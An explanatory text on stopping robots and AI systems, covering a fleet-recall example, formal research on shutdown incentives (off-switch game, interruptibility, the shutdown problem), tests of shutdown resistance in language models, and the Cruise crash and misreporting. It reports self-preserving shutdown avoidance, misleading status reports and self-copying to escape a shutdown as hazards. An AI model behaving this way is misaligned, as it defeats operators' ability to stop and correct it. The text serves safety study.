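The following example uses invented figures. An operator has 400 driverless cars on the road, 240 of them carrying passengers. Trips last 15 minutes, so 16 new ones begin every minute. At 5 p.m. the operator learns that a new software version makes a car brake hard for no reason about once in 200 trips.

1. **Stop new trips.** The operator refuses new bookings and cancels those whose passengers are still waiting. This takes seconds unless the manager on duty lacks the authority or wants more proof. A delay of 25 minutes puts another 400 trips on the road, with two more cases of sudden braking on average.

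2. **Finish or reroute current trips.** In normal traffic the last passenger gets out after 15 minutes. Congestion can double that, and some destinations may be in streets that are closed, so the operator should offer to drop passengers at a safe kerb nearby. Finishing the trips carries a risk of about 0.6 further cases of sudden braking, which is better than halting 240 occupied cars in traffic. If the fault were in the brakes themselves, the cars would have to pull over at the nearest safe place instead.

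3. **Clear priority roads.** This should begin at the same time as the first step, with fire station exits, hospital approaches, level crossings and tram tracks. It stalls if a car has a poor connection or remote staff are not allowed to move it. Suppose one car blocks a lane in which 15 vehicles arrive per minute, and the queue later clears as fast as it formed. The time that all drivers lose together is then

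   **total delay in minutes = arrivals per minute × (minutes blocked)²**

A 10-minute blockage causes 25 hours of total delay, and a 20-minute blockage causes 100 hours. An ambulance stuck behind the car is delayed for the full 10 or 20 minutes.

4. **Park.** The depot has room for 250 cars, but its gate admits only three a minute. If all 250 arrive within 20 minutes, 190 of them will be queuing in the street outside. The operator should therefore call them in gradually and keep the rest in car parks it has arranged beforehand. The other 150 cars also need spaces, and on a Friday evening many will be taken. A car that finds none has to keep driving with faulty software.

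5. **Recover.** Twelve cars cannot move by themselves. Four crews that need 40 minutes per car can collect them in two hours, or in four if heavy traffic doubles the time. The crews should start with the cars that block the most traffic, even if others are closer.

6. **Verify.** Engineers find the cause, correct it and check that every car has the new version, since an update can miss a few machines, as it did with two of the drones in Orlando. This step may stall because a restart has erased the records that would explain the fault. Each hour of suspended service costs 960 trips, so managers will be under pressure to accept a plausible explanation without testing it.

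7. **Restart in small groups.** If the old fault were still present, 600 trips would produce three cases of sudden braking on average, so 600 clean trips are good evidence that it has gone. A first group of 20 cars needs twelve and a half hours to complete them, and a second group of 100 needs two and a half. If the repair has failed, the first group will have a case of sudden braking about every four hours, compared with nearly five an hour if all 400 cars had returned at once.

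A fault may not appear if the first small group of cars drives only at night on quiet roads, so its trips should cover the same streets and hours as the full service. Running 20 cars also doesn't test whether the remote assistants can handle 400, so the operator has to watch the assistants' queue as it adds each group. The operator should decide before the restart how many recurrences of the fault will end it, because after a day without revenue a single recurrence will be easy to explain away.

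## Robot controllers with a reason to avoid being switched off

Most of the stops and shutdown sequences described so far assume that the robot's controller will help carry them out, or at least not prevent them. This assumption may fail for a controller that selects actions by how well they serve a goal, because a stopped robot does not finish its task.

Suppose a hospital robot has 20 meals to deliver, and its controller compares routes by how many meals the robot would deliver on each. The short route passes a nurse who often stops robots during the ward round, so the robot delivers 12 meals on average. On a longer route that avoids her, it delivers 18. The controller selects the longer route, as it would to avoid a broken lift, although nobody programmed it to avoid nurses and it has no wish to survive.

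The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals could all have a reason to avoid shutdown. Stuart Russell, also an AI researcher, gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off. This reason affects a robot's behaviour only if its controller's calculations include the possibility of being stopped and the robot can affect whether that happens. A factory arm that repeats a fixed path meets neither condition. When researchers write that a robot "prefers" something, they mean only that its controller ranks one outcome above another.

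### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can take the action it has in mind at once, bypassing the person, or it can switch itself off. It can also defer, proposing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or press the switch.

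Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch off | 0 |
| Defer to a perfectly informed person | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Deferring is worth more because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the other two choices, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could either help or do harm.

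People also make mistakes. If the person wrongly blocks a good action or allows a bad one with probability *e*, then

**value of deferring = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e**

If the person makes mistakes 20% of the time, deferring to them is worth 4 to the robot, compared with 2 for acting at once. At a 40% error rate the two options are worth the same, and above that the robot does better by bypassing the person.

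The 40% limit is the robot's own chance of being wrong. With equal gains and losses, a robot that thinks its action is probably good should defer only if the person errs less often than the robot expects to. A robot that is 99% sure would therefore defer only to someone who errs less than once in 100 decisions. This is a serious weakness because a robot that has misread its camera image may be very sure but wrong, and so have little reason to defer when it most needs correcting.

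Sometimes a robot should not defer to a person who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the child should not have an off switch. They also warn against making a robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it then cannot pick a useful action to propose. The loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

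### Objections to the game

The game assumes that the robot aims at the person's good, that waiting does no harm and that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. With real robots, waiting often does harm. If a load is slipping and the delay reduces the payoff by 5, deferring even to a perfect supervisor is worth only 1, compared with 2 for acting. Waymo's cars blocked streets during the San Francisco blackout because they waited for confirmation.

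Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that other sources of information could change the result. A robot might disable its off switch, learn from another source whether an action is good, and then decide whether to take it.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot's best choice can be to bypass a perfectly rational person if the robot has information that the person lacks. For example, a robot's camera might show a crack in a shelf that the supervisor cannot see. When the robot starts to unload the shelf without an order, she presses stop. Her decision is reasonable given what she can see, but it has the same effect on the robot's calculation as an error would. Showing her the crack first would remove much of this problem, if there is time.

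*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions whether the robot would value what it learns from the person, and whether it could be certain of learning people's actual preferences. Both points matter because the rise from 2 to 6 in the example comes entirely from what the robot learns from the person's decision.

The original study also used specific mathematical forms for the robot's uncertainty and the person's errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes these forms as typically unrealistic and uses five statistics to solve the game for any robot beliefs and any pattern of human errors. An engineer would still have to estimate those statistics for real supervisors.

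### Robots that learn from interruptions

A robot can also learn by trial and error to avoid being switched off. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that earn more. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. On half of its trips outside it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in. Those trips earn nothing, so going outside earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside even though its owner wanted the boxes brought in.

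Orseau and Armstrong call a robot safely interruptible if interruptions do not change what it learns in the long run. It should end up behaving as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, so that it neither avoids stops nor seeks them. Whether a program has this property depends on how it updates its estimate of an action's value:

**new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × value of the next action)**

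Here α sets how fast the estimate changes, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, even if the robot did not take it. Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot did take, which may have been a forced stop.

Suppose a cart can deliver a parcel worth 10 through corridor A, where staff stop it half the time, or one worth 8 through corridor B, where nobody does. If a stop earns nothing and later rewards count almost fully, Q-learning values corridor A at about 10 and Sarsa at about 5. The Sarsa cart therefore moves to corridor B, away from the people who stop it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not, but Sarsa can be made so by learning from an action its own program would have selected, rather than the forced one.

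The proof requires the program to treat the stop as a temporary change in its own behaviour. If an emergency stop cuts the power and the cart's log shows only that it entered corridor A and earned nothing, Q-learning will also lower its estimate of the corridor's value. Deleting the interrupted trips from the log is not a reliable fix, because Orseau and Armstrong expect the deletions to introduce another bias.

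The result also extends to an idealised agent that learns to act well in any environment governed by fixed, computable rules, though no real computer could run it. This is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine must resist shutdown.

The guarantee requires the stop command to fail sometimes during learning so that the robot explores enough. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the robot could ignore one command in ten after 100 visits to the same situation, and one in 100 after 10,000 visits. That may be tolerable in a simulator, but it would be unacceptable on a factory floor with workers nearby.

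Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the failures could die out faster. They also do not know whether every learning method can be made safe, and they name policy search as a doubtful case. Engineers often train walking robots with methods of this kind, which adjust the robot's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Scheduled stops are also unresolved. A robot that is switched off at 2 a.m. every night should put down its load beforehand, but it has no reason to do so if it acts as if no stop will ever come.

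### The shutdown problem

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks whether one design can meet three requirements:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button.
2. It does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
3. Otherwise it pursues its goals competently.

He proves three theorems about agents whose preferences meet certain conditions, most of which look harmless. For example, an agent that ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C.

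The first theorem covers an agent that can influence the shutdown button without giving up anything else it values. Such an agent will try to prevent the press if it even slightly prefers to keep running, and will try to cause the press if it prefers to stop. This rules out rewarding the robot for every stop as a fix. If the reward is slightly too large, a robot might block a walkway to make somebody press the button.

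The second theorem shows why a useful agent will usually have such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run before shutdown or a long one, which gives 36 pairs of one short and one long run. Suppose the agent is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long run. Since it prefers four facts to three, it must then prefer four in a long run to three in a short one. By this reasoning, it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six pairs, and it prefers one of them in the other 30 or more.

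The third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to influence a later shutdown, so a patient agent may interfere with the button even when this takes a lot of effort. For example, an agent that would rather find 101 facts in the next period than 50 in this one would give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. An impatient agent would be safer but less useful, because most worthwhile tasks require some work before they produce results.

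Engineers could instead train the agent to avoid interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that this would be reliable, because the agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference it encountered in training, or might later find an opportunity large enough to outweigh its aversion. He examined the conditions of his theorems and found none that engineers could clearly violate while keeping the agent both useful and easy to shut down. The theorems do not prove that the problem is unsolvable or that any existing robot behaves this way.

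Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the first theorem leaves out the effect of being asked to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. In the same way, a robot can infer from a shutdown request that something may be wrong, as in the off-switch game, and a robot that gives weight to human wishes would then no longer rank continuing above stopping. Thorstad is arguing against using these theorems to predict an existential catastrophe, and his point is strong for that purpose. It is less reassuring for someone working next to a robot, because a robot that ignores one stop request in 100 can still crush a hand.

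Other researchers have argued that agents are likely to avoid shutdown because many possible goals would favour doing so. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that we can infer little about what an agent with one particular goal will do from how agents behave under most variations of that goal. This objection applies to robots because engineers do not pick a robot's goals at random.

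Thornley proposes an agent that has no preference between a long run and a short one, but still prefers better results to worse ones in runs of the same length. Critics have argued that such an agent would choose options plainly worse than others open to it. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* disputes this with several theorems. In 2026 Thornley, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents of this kind to collect coins on a simulated grid. The agents collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length of run and chose between the lengths almost at random.

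Thorstad objects that this randomness sacrifices a lot of reward. Even if the agent could collect 100 coins in a longer run and only one in a short run, it would pick the short run half the time. A warehouse cart with the same training might be as likely to let its battery run flat as to recharge it, if a flat battery counted as a shutdown. The operator could avoid this problem by having a separate program handle charging. In general, the loss should be small for a robot that has few ways to affect how long it runs.

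*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) connects this work with the off-switch game. It treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which a machine helps a person whose preferences it does not fully know.

### Tests on language models

Some language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, have interfered with shutdown in tests (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*). Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a demonstration on a physical robot.

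Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes the shutdown resistance it examined to unclear instructions. Researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to finish a set of maths problems and also to allow a shutdown that would come before it could finish. The model complied at once in 84% of trials. When they made clear that shutdown took priority over everything else and explained how to comply, it complied in all 1,000 trials, even when they added that a newer model would replace it. With the clearer instructions, two OpenAI models also complied in all 500 of their trials each. When the shutdown came only after the task was complete, all three models complied without clarification.

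The researchers do not claim that their wording would work everywhere. Palisade's clarified instructions reduced the interference but did not end it, and they were less effective than Google DeepMind's when the DeepMind team tried them. Gemini's reasoning often included the possibility that the situation was a test, so the model's behaviour may not show what it would do in a real shutdown.

A commenter on the post objected that the models had still reasoned that a shutdown would stop them from finishing, which is the incentive that worries researchers. Another replied that this reasoning concerned only the task and did not show a general drive to keep operating. Both points are compatible with the hospital robot, which avoids the nurse only so that it can deliver its meals. The results make a survival drive a less likely explanation, but conflicting instructions are common in ordinary work.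 A robot told to finish its round by noon and to stop when asked needs a rule for which instruction takes priority.

### A stop outside the controller

Engineers can make a controller's preferences irrelevant to shutdown by adding a stop that bypasses the controller, such as the independent safety circuit on a factory arm. Thornley applies the same logic to MuZero, a game-playing program. MuZero almost certainly does not know that people could shut it down, and it cannot prevent them from doing so, so whether it stops depends only on what they want.

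The stop keeps this property only while the controller has no access to it. Suppose an engineer lets the controller reset the safety circuit to avoid walking over after every false alarm. The stop button still works, but the robot can start again without anyone's permission. Humanoids pose a harder problem, because stopping one without letting it fall requires the software that people may no longer trust.

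A stop button also depends on someone deciding to press it, and the controller can influence that decision without touching the circuit. If a supervisor in another room relies on the robot's status messages, and training rewarded uninterrupted work, the robot may have learned to send reassuring messages rather than accurate ones. A fixed camera that the robot does not control would let the supervisor check.

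Stopping one robot also does not stop software that controls others. *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes a system's decision to obey a shutdown instruction from the shutdown itself, which must include any subagents (other agents acting on the system's behalf). Suppose a server directs 50 warehouse carts and wrongly lists a walkway as clear. A worker stops the first cart that enters the walkway. The server registers an unfinished job and sends the next cart along the same route, as an ordinary dispatch program would.

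Staff could send a stop command to the whole fleet, but the command might have to pass through the faulty server. If the carts have watchdog timers, which stop them when commands cease, staff can unplug the server instead of relying on its software. This depends on knowing where the software runs. If it had copied itself to other machines, the carts could keep receiving commands after staff unplugged the server.

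## How operators and regulators respond to an incident

Even if the controller cannot block a stop, someone still has to use it. After a serious incident, the decision to stop soon passes from the person beside the robot to managers and regulators. They must decide whether other robots of the same type should keep running, usually before anyone knows exactly what happened.

### From detection to restart

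An incident response normally goes through seven stages.

| Stage | Who usually acts | What commonly goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The robot, a remote assistant or a bystander | The robot classifies a serious event as a minor one. |
| Verify | The operator's staff at the scene | They work out who was to blame before they work out what the robot did. |
| Contain | The operator or a regulator | Managers wait for proof before they restrict the other robots. |
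| Preserve evidence | Staff at the scene and the police | A restart erases the records, or only the operator has them. |
| Notify | The operator's managers and lawyers | Regulators receive an early account that nobody later corrects. |
| Correct | The manufacturer's engineers | The repair covers this incident but not similar ones. |
| Decide on restart | The operator, sometimes with a regulator's consent | The people who lose money during the stop decide when it ends. |

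Containment should begin before verification is complete. As with the stray warehouse carts, an early restriction protects people while staff look for the cause. If they find nothing wrong, the operator has lost only a few days of work.

Rescuers can destroy evidence without meaning to. Firefighters who find a person under a robot may have to cut its power, which erases anything the robot held only in working memory. The robot should therefore continuously save its records to storage that survives a power cut. Someone other than the operator should also get an early copy, because the operator has an interest in what the records show.

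Operators also have to decide how serious an incident is. Eide and Holt propose fixing the consequences in advance. If a departure from procedure injured nobody, staff would only have to log it. An injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, would automatically revoke the robot's authorisation and require a report to the authorities. This would keep managers from talking themselves into a weaker response, but somebody would still have to classify the incident, often with little information. The robotaxi company Cruise took about two hours to give its worst accident the highest severity level.

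### The Cruise collision

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk in downtown San Francisco. She had entered the crosswalk against a red light. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise taxi, and the Nissan's driver fled. The taxi hit her, braked to a stop and then moved forward again, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres). She was seriously injured but survived.

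Cruise's car did not cause the first impact, and Cruise maintains that the second was unavoidable. But the car had already stopped when it began to drag the woman. Cruise explained in a blog post that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact. A person hit by the side of a car is likely to be lying next to it, whereas a person hit by the front may be underneath.

The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the cause and found three errors. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her and was wrong about its own position. Together these errors led the car to keep going instead of making an emergency stop.

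The car then began pulling over out of traffic, as its designers had intended for a minor collision. It could have driven up to 100 feet, or a full block, to find a place to stop. It halted after 20 feet because it detected interference with a tyre, so it may never have detected that a person was underneath.

A driverless car can sensibly pull over after scraping a bumper, but if it hits a person whose position is uncertain, it should stay where it is until a human has located them. Moving with someone underneath would almost certainly injure them further, while other drivers can usually see and avoid a stationary car with its hazard lights on.

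Nobody could have intervened in time once the car began to move. A federal official later put its speed at about 7.5 miles per hour. If it accelerated evenly to that speed and then braked evenly, it covered the 20 feet in about 3.6 seconds. According to Cruise's internal notes, one remote assistant saw that the car was already pulling over, but that was hardly enough time to understand what was happening, decide and send a stop command.

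### What Cruise knew and disclosed

The fullest account of the following weeks is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors, commissioned the report, and Cruise filed it with California's utilities commission (Cruise, 2024).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 October, evening | Support staff arrive within 15 minutes. A contractor photographs a trail of blood on the street. |
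| 3 October, 12:53 a.m. | Cruise issues a press statement. Its authors do not yet know about the dragging. |
| 2:14 a.m. | The car's full 45-second video is ready, but the system notifies nobody until 6:28 a.m. |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer who has studied the car's data tells a chat channel with 77 members that it moved after the impact, apparently with the woman underneath. |
| 6:00–6:45 a.m. | More than 100 people join a crisis meeting at which the dragging comes up. Senior leaders then discuss it separately. |
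| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA. |
| 11:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). |
| 12:40 p.m. | Engineers ask whether to ground the fleet. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decide against it. |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files its first written report to NHTSA, which omits the dragging. |

The contractor's photographs were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m., and more than 100 employees opened the database that day. The system did not record who looked at the photographs. Cruise had a written plan for such incidents, but at least one employee said staff had abandoned it as too laborious.

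Cruise's leaders concentrated on the press, which had at first blamed the robotaxi for the whole accident. They played reporters a 21-second, slowed-down version of a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman first. Staff also told reporters that the robotaxi had stopped immediately after the impact, and were still saying so that afternoon, when senior members of the communications team knew it was false.

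Cruise planned to play the full video for regulators and wait for questions. At the NHTSA meeting, the picture kept freezing, and according to two participants, the presenter paused the video after the impact and never resumed it. Someone said that the last thing anyone would want was for the car to move with a pedestrian underneath. None of the six Cruise employees mentioned that it had. Cruise sent NHTSA the complete video less than three hours later.

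The DMV said that the video it saw ended at the car's first stop. Most of the Cruise employees who were present remembered playing the whole video, but one agreed with the DMV, and a search of the presenter's computer did not resolve the disagreement. Two employees thought the presenter had mentioned a "minimal risk condition". A regulator would know the term, but would not learn from it that someone was trapped under the car while it was reaching that condition.

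Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. NHTSA asked for details from before, during and after the crash, but Cruise had left the first report mainly to a paralegal who did not know about the dragging, and the lawyers who reviewed the report did not add it. In the second report, on 10 October, Cruise said there were no updates, although Forbes had by then published a local politician's claim about the dragging. Cruise did not describe the dragging to NHTSA in writing until 3 November, after General Motors had pressed it to do so.

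Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that Cruise had meant to deceive them. The finding about intent deserves some caution because the firm worked for Cruise and General Motors, and it interviewed 88 employees and contractors but no regulators. It also heard secondhand that a participant in the DMV meeting had been relieved that nobody noticed the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

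### The suspension and the end of the service

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the collision. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Engineers could correct the safety problem with new software, but that would not address the company's misrepresentation.

Cruise then paused its driverless service everywhere. In November 2023 it recalled 950 cars to install software that would keep them stationary after a similar collision. *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (OPB, 2024) reports that the chief executive and other senior executives resigned. Fortune (2024) reports that the company laid off about a quarter of its staff. According to Smart Cities Dive, the justice department and the financial regulator opened investigations in addition to those by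 NHTSA and the state utilities commission.

In 2024, Cruise paid $112,500 to the state commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a criminal fine of $500,000, all for what it had reported or failed to report. These were small sums for a company in which General Motors had invested more than $10 billion, so losing the permit was a far heavier sanction. That December, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. The collision was probably only part of the reason.

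The car malfunctioned for a few seconds, but Cruise's failure to be fully honest about it lasted about a month. The woman would have suffered the same injuries if Cruise had been honest, but the DMV could have considered a suspension on the first morning. Even if better software had kept the car where it was, Cruise's reporting process could still have hidden the next serious fault.

### Official powers to stop robots

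Regulators can intervene in several ways, and most of them do not switch anything off.

| Measure | Effect on the robots | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permit suspension | They must stop operating. | It works only where robots need a permit, and only within the regulator's territory. |
| Recall | The manufacturer must repair them. | They may keep running in the meantime. |
| Reporting duty | None directly. | The regulator depends on what the operator includes. |
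| Required stop function | Somebody must be able to halt them. | It does not oblige anyone to use it. |

Regulators can suspend operations quickly. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second crash, before anyone had established the cause and after China and Europe had already grounded it. California's DMV took 22 days to suspend Cruise, partly because it learned from another agency that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian. The DMV has since imposed narrower restrictions, such as barring Waymo's cars from freeways but not from city streets. China's halt on permits after the Wuhan failure only stopped fleets from growing.

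Factory arms and warehouse carts generally need no operating permit. If an American workplace inspector finds an imminent danger, such as a robot that keeps entering a walkway, the inspector cannot close the site. Perez explains that the labour department must ask a court for an order. In the meantime, the inspector can only warn the employer and the workers.

Many recalls are software updates that don't require the machines to go back to the factory. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars over a driver-assistance feature. It added new warnings and restrictions through an over-the-air update, and every car stayed on the road. Waymo's school-bus recall covered cars that already had the new software. A recall is mainly a legal duty to repair, so a regulator who wants the robots to stop before the repair usually needs another power.

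In June 2025, NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting serious driverless-car crashes, such as Cruise's, from one day to five. The extra time may help companies establish the facts and file more accurate reports, but the regulator may also learn four days later of a fault that affects a whole fleet. A short notice on the first day and a full report on the fifth would avoid this trade-off.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The system's maker must build in this ability, and the company using the system must arrange for someone to oversee it. Perez points out that neither duty specifies who may order a halt, what evidence they need, or what happens if the stop comes too late. The act also requires users to suspend a system when they have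 reason to think it poses a risk, but sets no conditions for restarting it.

The July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, they may apply directly to very few robots, because driverless cars and drones come under the EU's separate vehicle and aviation rules, and machinery probably has its own rules now too. Those rules will have to define a safe state for each kind of machine.

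### Perez's theory of stopping

Perez, a legal scholar, argues that a stop button is only part of what it takes to stop a dangerous machine. He asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping one:

1. What can people physically stop, where, and with what side effects?
2. Who has the authority to stop it?
3. What evidence is enough to justify a stop?
4. Whose knowledge counts when people decide?

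An escalator is a simple case. Anyone may press its red stop button in an emergency, since the danger is visible and no expertise is necessary. In a chemical plant, trained operators have the authority to stop the process, and instruments supply much of the evidence. On a railway, a passenger may know that a carriage is on fire, but only the controller knows where the other trains are.

The questions separate problems that look alike from outside. Cruise had the technical means to ground its fleet, since its leaders discussed doing so as a real option. Vogt and West had the authority to order it but decided they had too little data to justify a shutdown. Nothing in Quinn Emanuel's account suggests that Cruise had set a threshold in advance, and without one almost any amount of data can seem too little. The first people to know about the dragging were a contractor on the street and an engineer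 with access to the car's data. Neither could order a shutdown, and what the contractor had learned went into a database.

The theory does not predict which of the four will fail or give a rule for weighing them against one another. It works best as a list of questions for an operator to answer before an incident. The answers should include people's names and the deputies who cover for them overnight.

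### The study of 1,213 incidents

Perez tested his ideas on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each independently coded 1,400 incidents. They recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI had been incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

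In 972 of these cases, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, companies withdrew the system in 76 cases, agencies ordered a halt in 58 and courts did so in 41. A platform or cloud provider cut the system off in 34, and an automatic cutoff worked in only 32.

In 340 of the incidents without a stop, Perez found that a stop was available but not used. In the other 632, a stop would have been possible in principle, but either nobody had the legal authority to require it (506 cases) or nobody had built the technology (126). But the gap was usually technical in cases involving physical harm (51 of 64) or highly autonomous systems (30 of 35).

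The finding about physical harm is the most relevant one for robots, but only nine of the 51 technical gaps behind it involved robots. Another 15 involved vehicles, and 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

A "technical gap" can be a failure to detect danger as well as a missing brake. One of Perez's examples is a Tesla that drove under a lorry in 2016 because its cameras did not distinguish the white trailer from the bright sky. Another is a security robot that ran into a small child in a shopping mall. Both machines could stop, but neither detected the danger in time. An extra stop button would not have helped in either case, but better detection or a lower speed could have.

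What counts as a stop is also not always clear. The mall took its security robots out of service within days, but Perez records no stop in that incident because he excludes withdrawals made after the harm is complete. Yet he counts Uber's decision to suspend its test programme after its car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. Both companies acted after the injury and kept the machines from causing another, so it is hard to see why only one counts.

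A similar doubt applies to the two incidents in which Perez found a system resisting a stop. In one, a Cruise car drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over in 2022. Cruise said at the time that the car had yielded and then moved to the nearest safe place. If so, it was making the same kind of manoeuvre as the car that later dragged the woman in San Francisco, and an onlooker can mistake a designer's poor choice of when to pull over for resistance.

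The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of cases. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two coders who nearly always answered "nothing" would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

**kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Perez reports a kappa of 0.46 for this question, which implies a chance agreement of about 63%. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The models agreed in 60% of cases on whether a stop would have been possible, with a kappa of 0.32, so their answers to that question are fairly unreliable. There is no agreement figure for the further split into legal and technical gaps.

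Perez resolved the disagreements using rules he registered after the models had finished coding and he had previewed 200 incidents. He decided disputed cases about physical harm and autonomous systems himself. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases in which the models had agreed, and corrected five. But he mostly settled close calls against his own argument, and deciding them the other way would raise the share without a stop to about 86%.

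The bigger problem is that the database mostly records failures. Suppose 1,000 robots develop a dangerous fault and 900 are stopped so early that nobody reports it. The other 100 enter the database, and 20 of them are stopped later. The database then shows that 80% were not stopped, although the true figure is 8%. Perez acknowledges this bias. His result describes how reported incidents tend to end and is not a reliable basis for estimating how often stops work.

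In a separate survey, Perez examined 40 sets of rules and policies on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system. None of them fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume. Robots are better protected than this count suggests, because the machinery standards on emergency stops apply whether or not a machine uses AI, but those standards do not help a manager decide whether to ground a fleet.

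### Early stops and false alarms

A person who could stop a machine has to weigh the harm of waiting against the cost of stopping for nothing. It is worth stopping when

**chance of real danger > C ÷ (C + H)**

where C is the cost of a needless stop and H is the harm that a justified stop would prevent. If H is 99 times C, the threshold is 1%. Someone who always stopped exactly at that threshold would be wrong 99 times out of 100 and would still be acting correctly. A manager who looked only at the record of false alarms would probably tell them to be more careful.

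People often fail to stop a machine even when the danger is obvious. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at a transit station in Somerville, near Boston. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. Two riders briefly tried to pull him free. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21 a.m., and McCluskey died ten days later.

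The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the stop buttons. In July the same escalator trapped another person, and this time someone pressed the button within about two minutes. The rescue shows that ordinary riders can use the button once they think of it. It is not enough to show that the campaign worked, since news of the death may have had the same effect.

Trained people hesitate too. Airline pilots are supposed to break off a landing if the approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of such cases. Most of the other landings presumably end well, so pilots learn that they can get away with continuing.

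Operators have reason to fear false alarms. A sudden escalator stop can throw riders off balance, and Washington's transit authority once did not publicise its stop buttons because it feared pranks. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. A British train company counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. A button on a delivery robot in a busy street would attract similar pranks, but they would do little harm if the robot stopped gently and could soon continue, so the designer can make that button large.

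Stopping a whole industry needlessly costs far more. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government issued a new order to the same effect, drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two companies later went bankrupt. The court's objection would be weaker against an order to stop a fleet of robots, because machines that run the same software usually share the same fault.

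Vogt called the San Francisco collision an extremely rare "edge case". Cruise later estimated in its recall report that a similar collision would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, but its cars had driven only a little over five million. One such collision in that distance is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate anywhere from one every 0.9 million miles to one every 200 million. If the fleet drove another million miles before the suspension (an assumed figure), the chance of a second such collision was between 1% and 10% by Cruise's estimate, and could have been as high as 67% at the highest rate in the 95% range.

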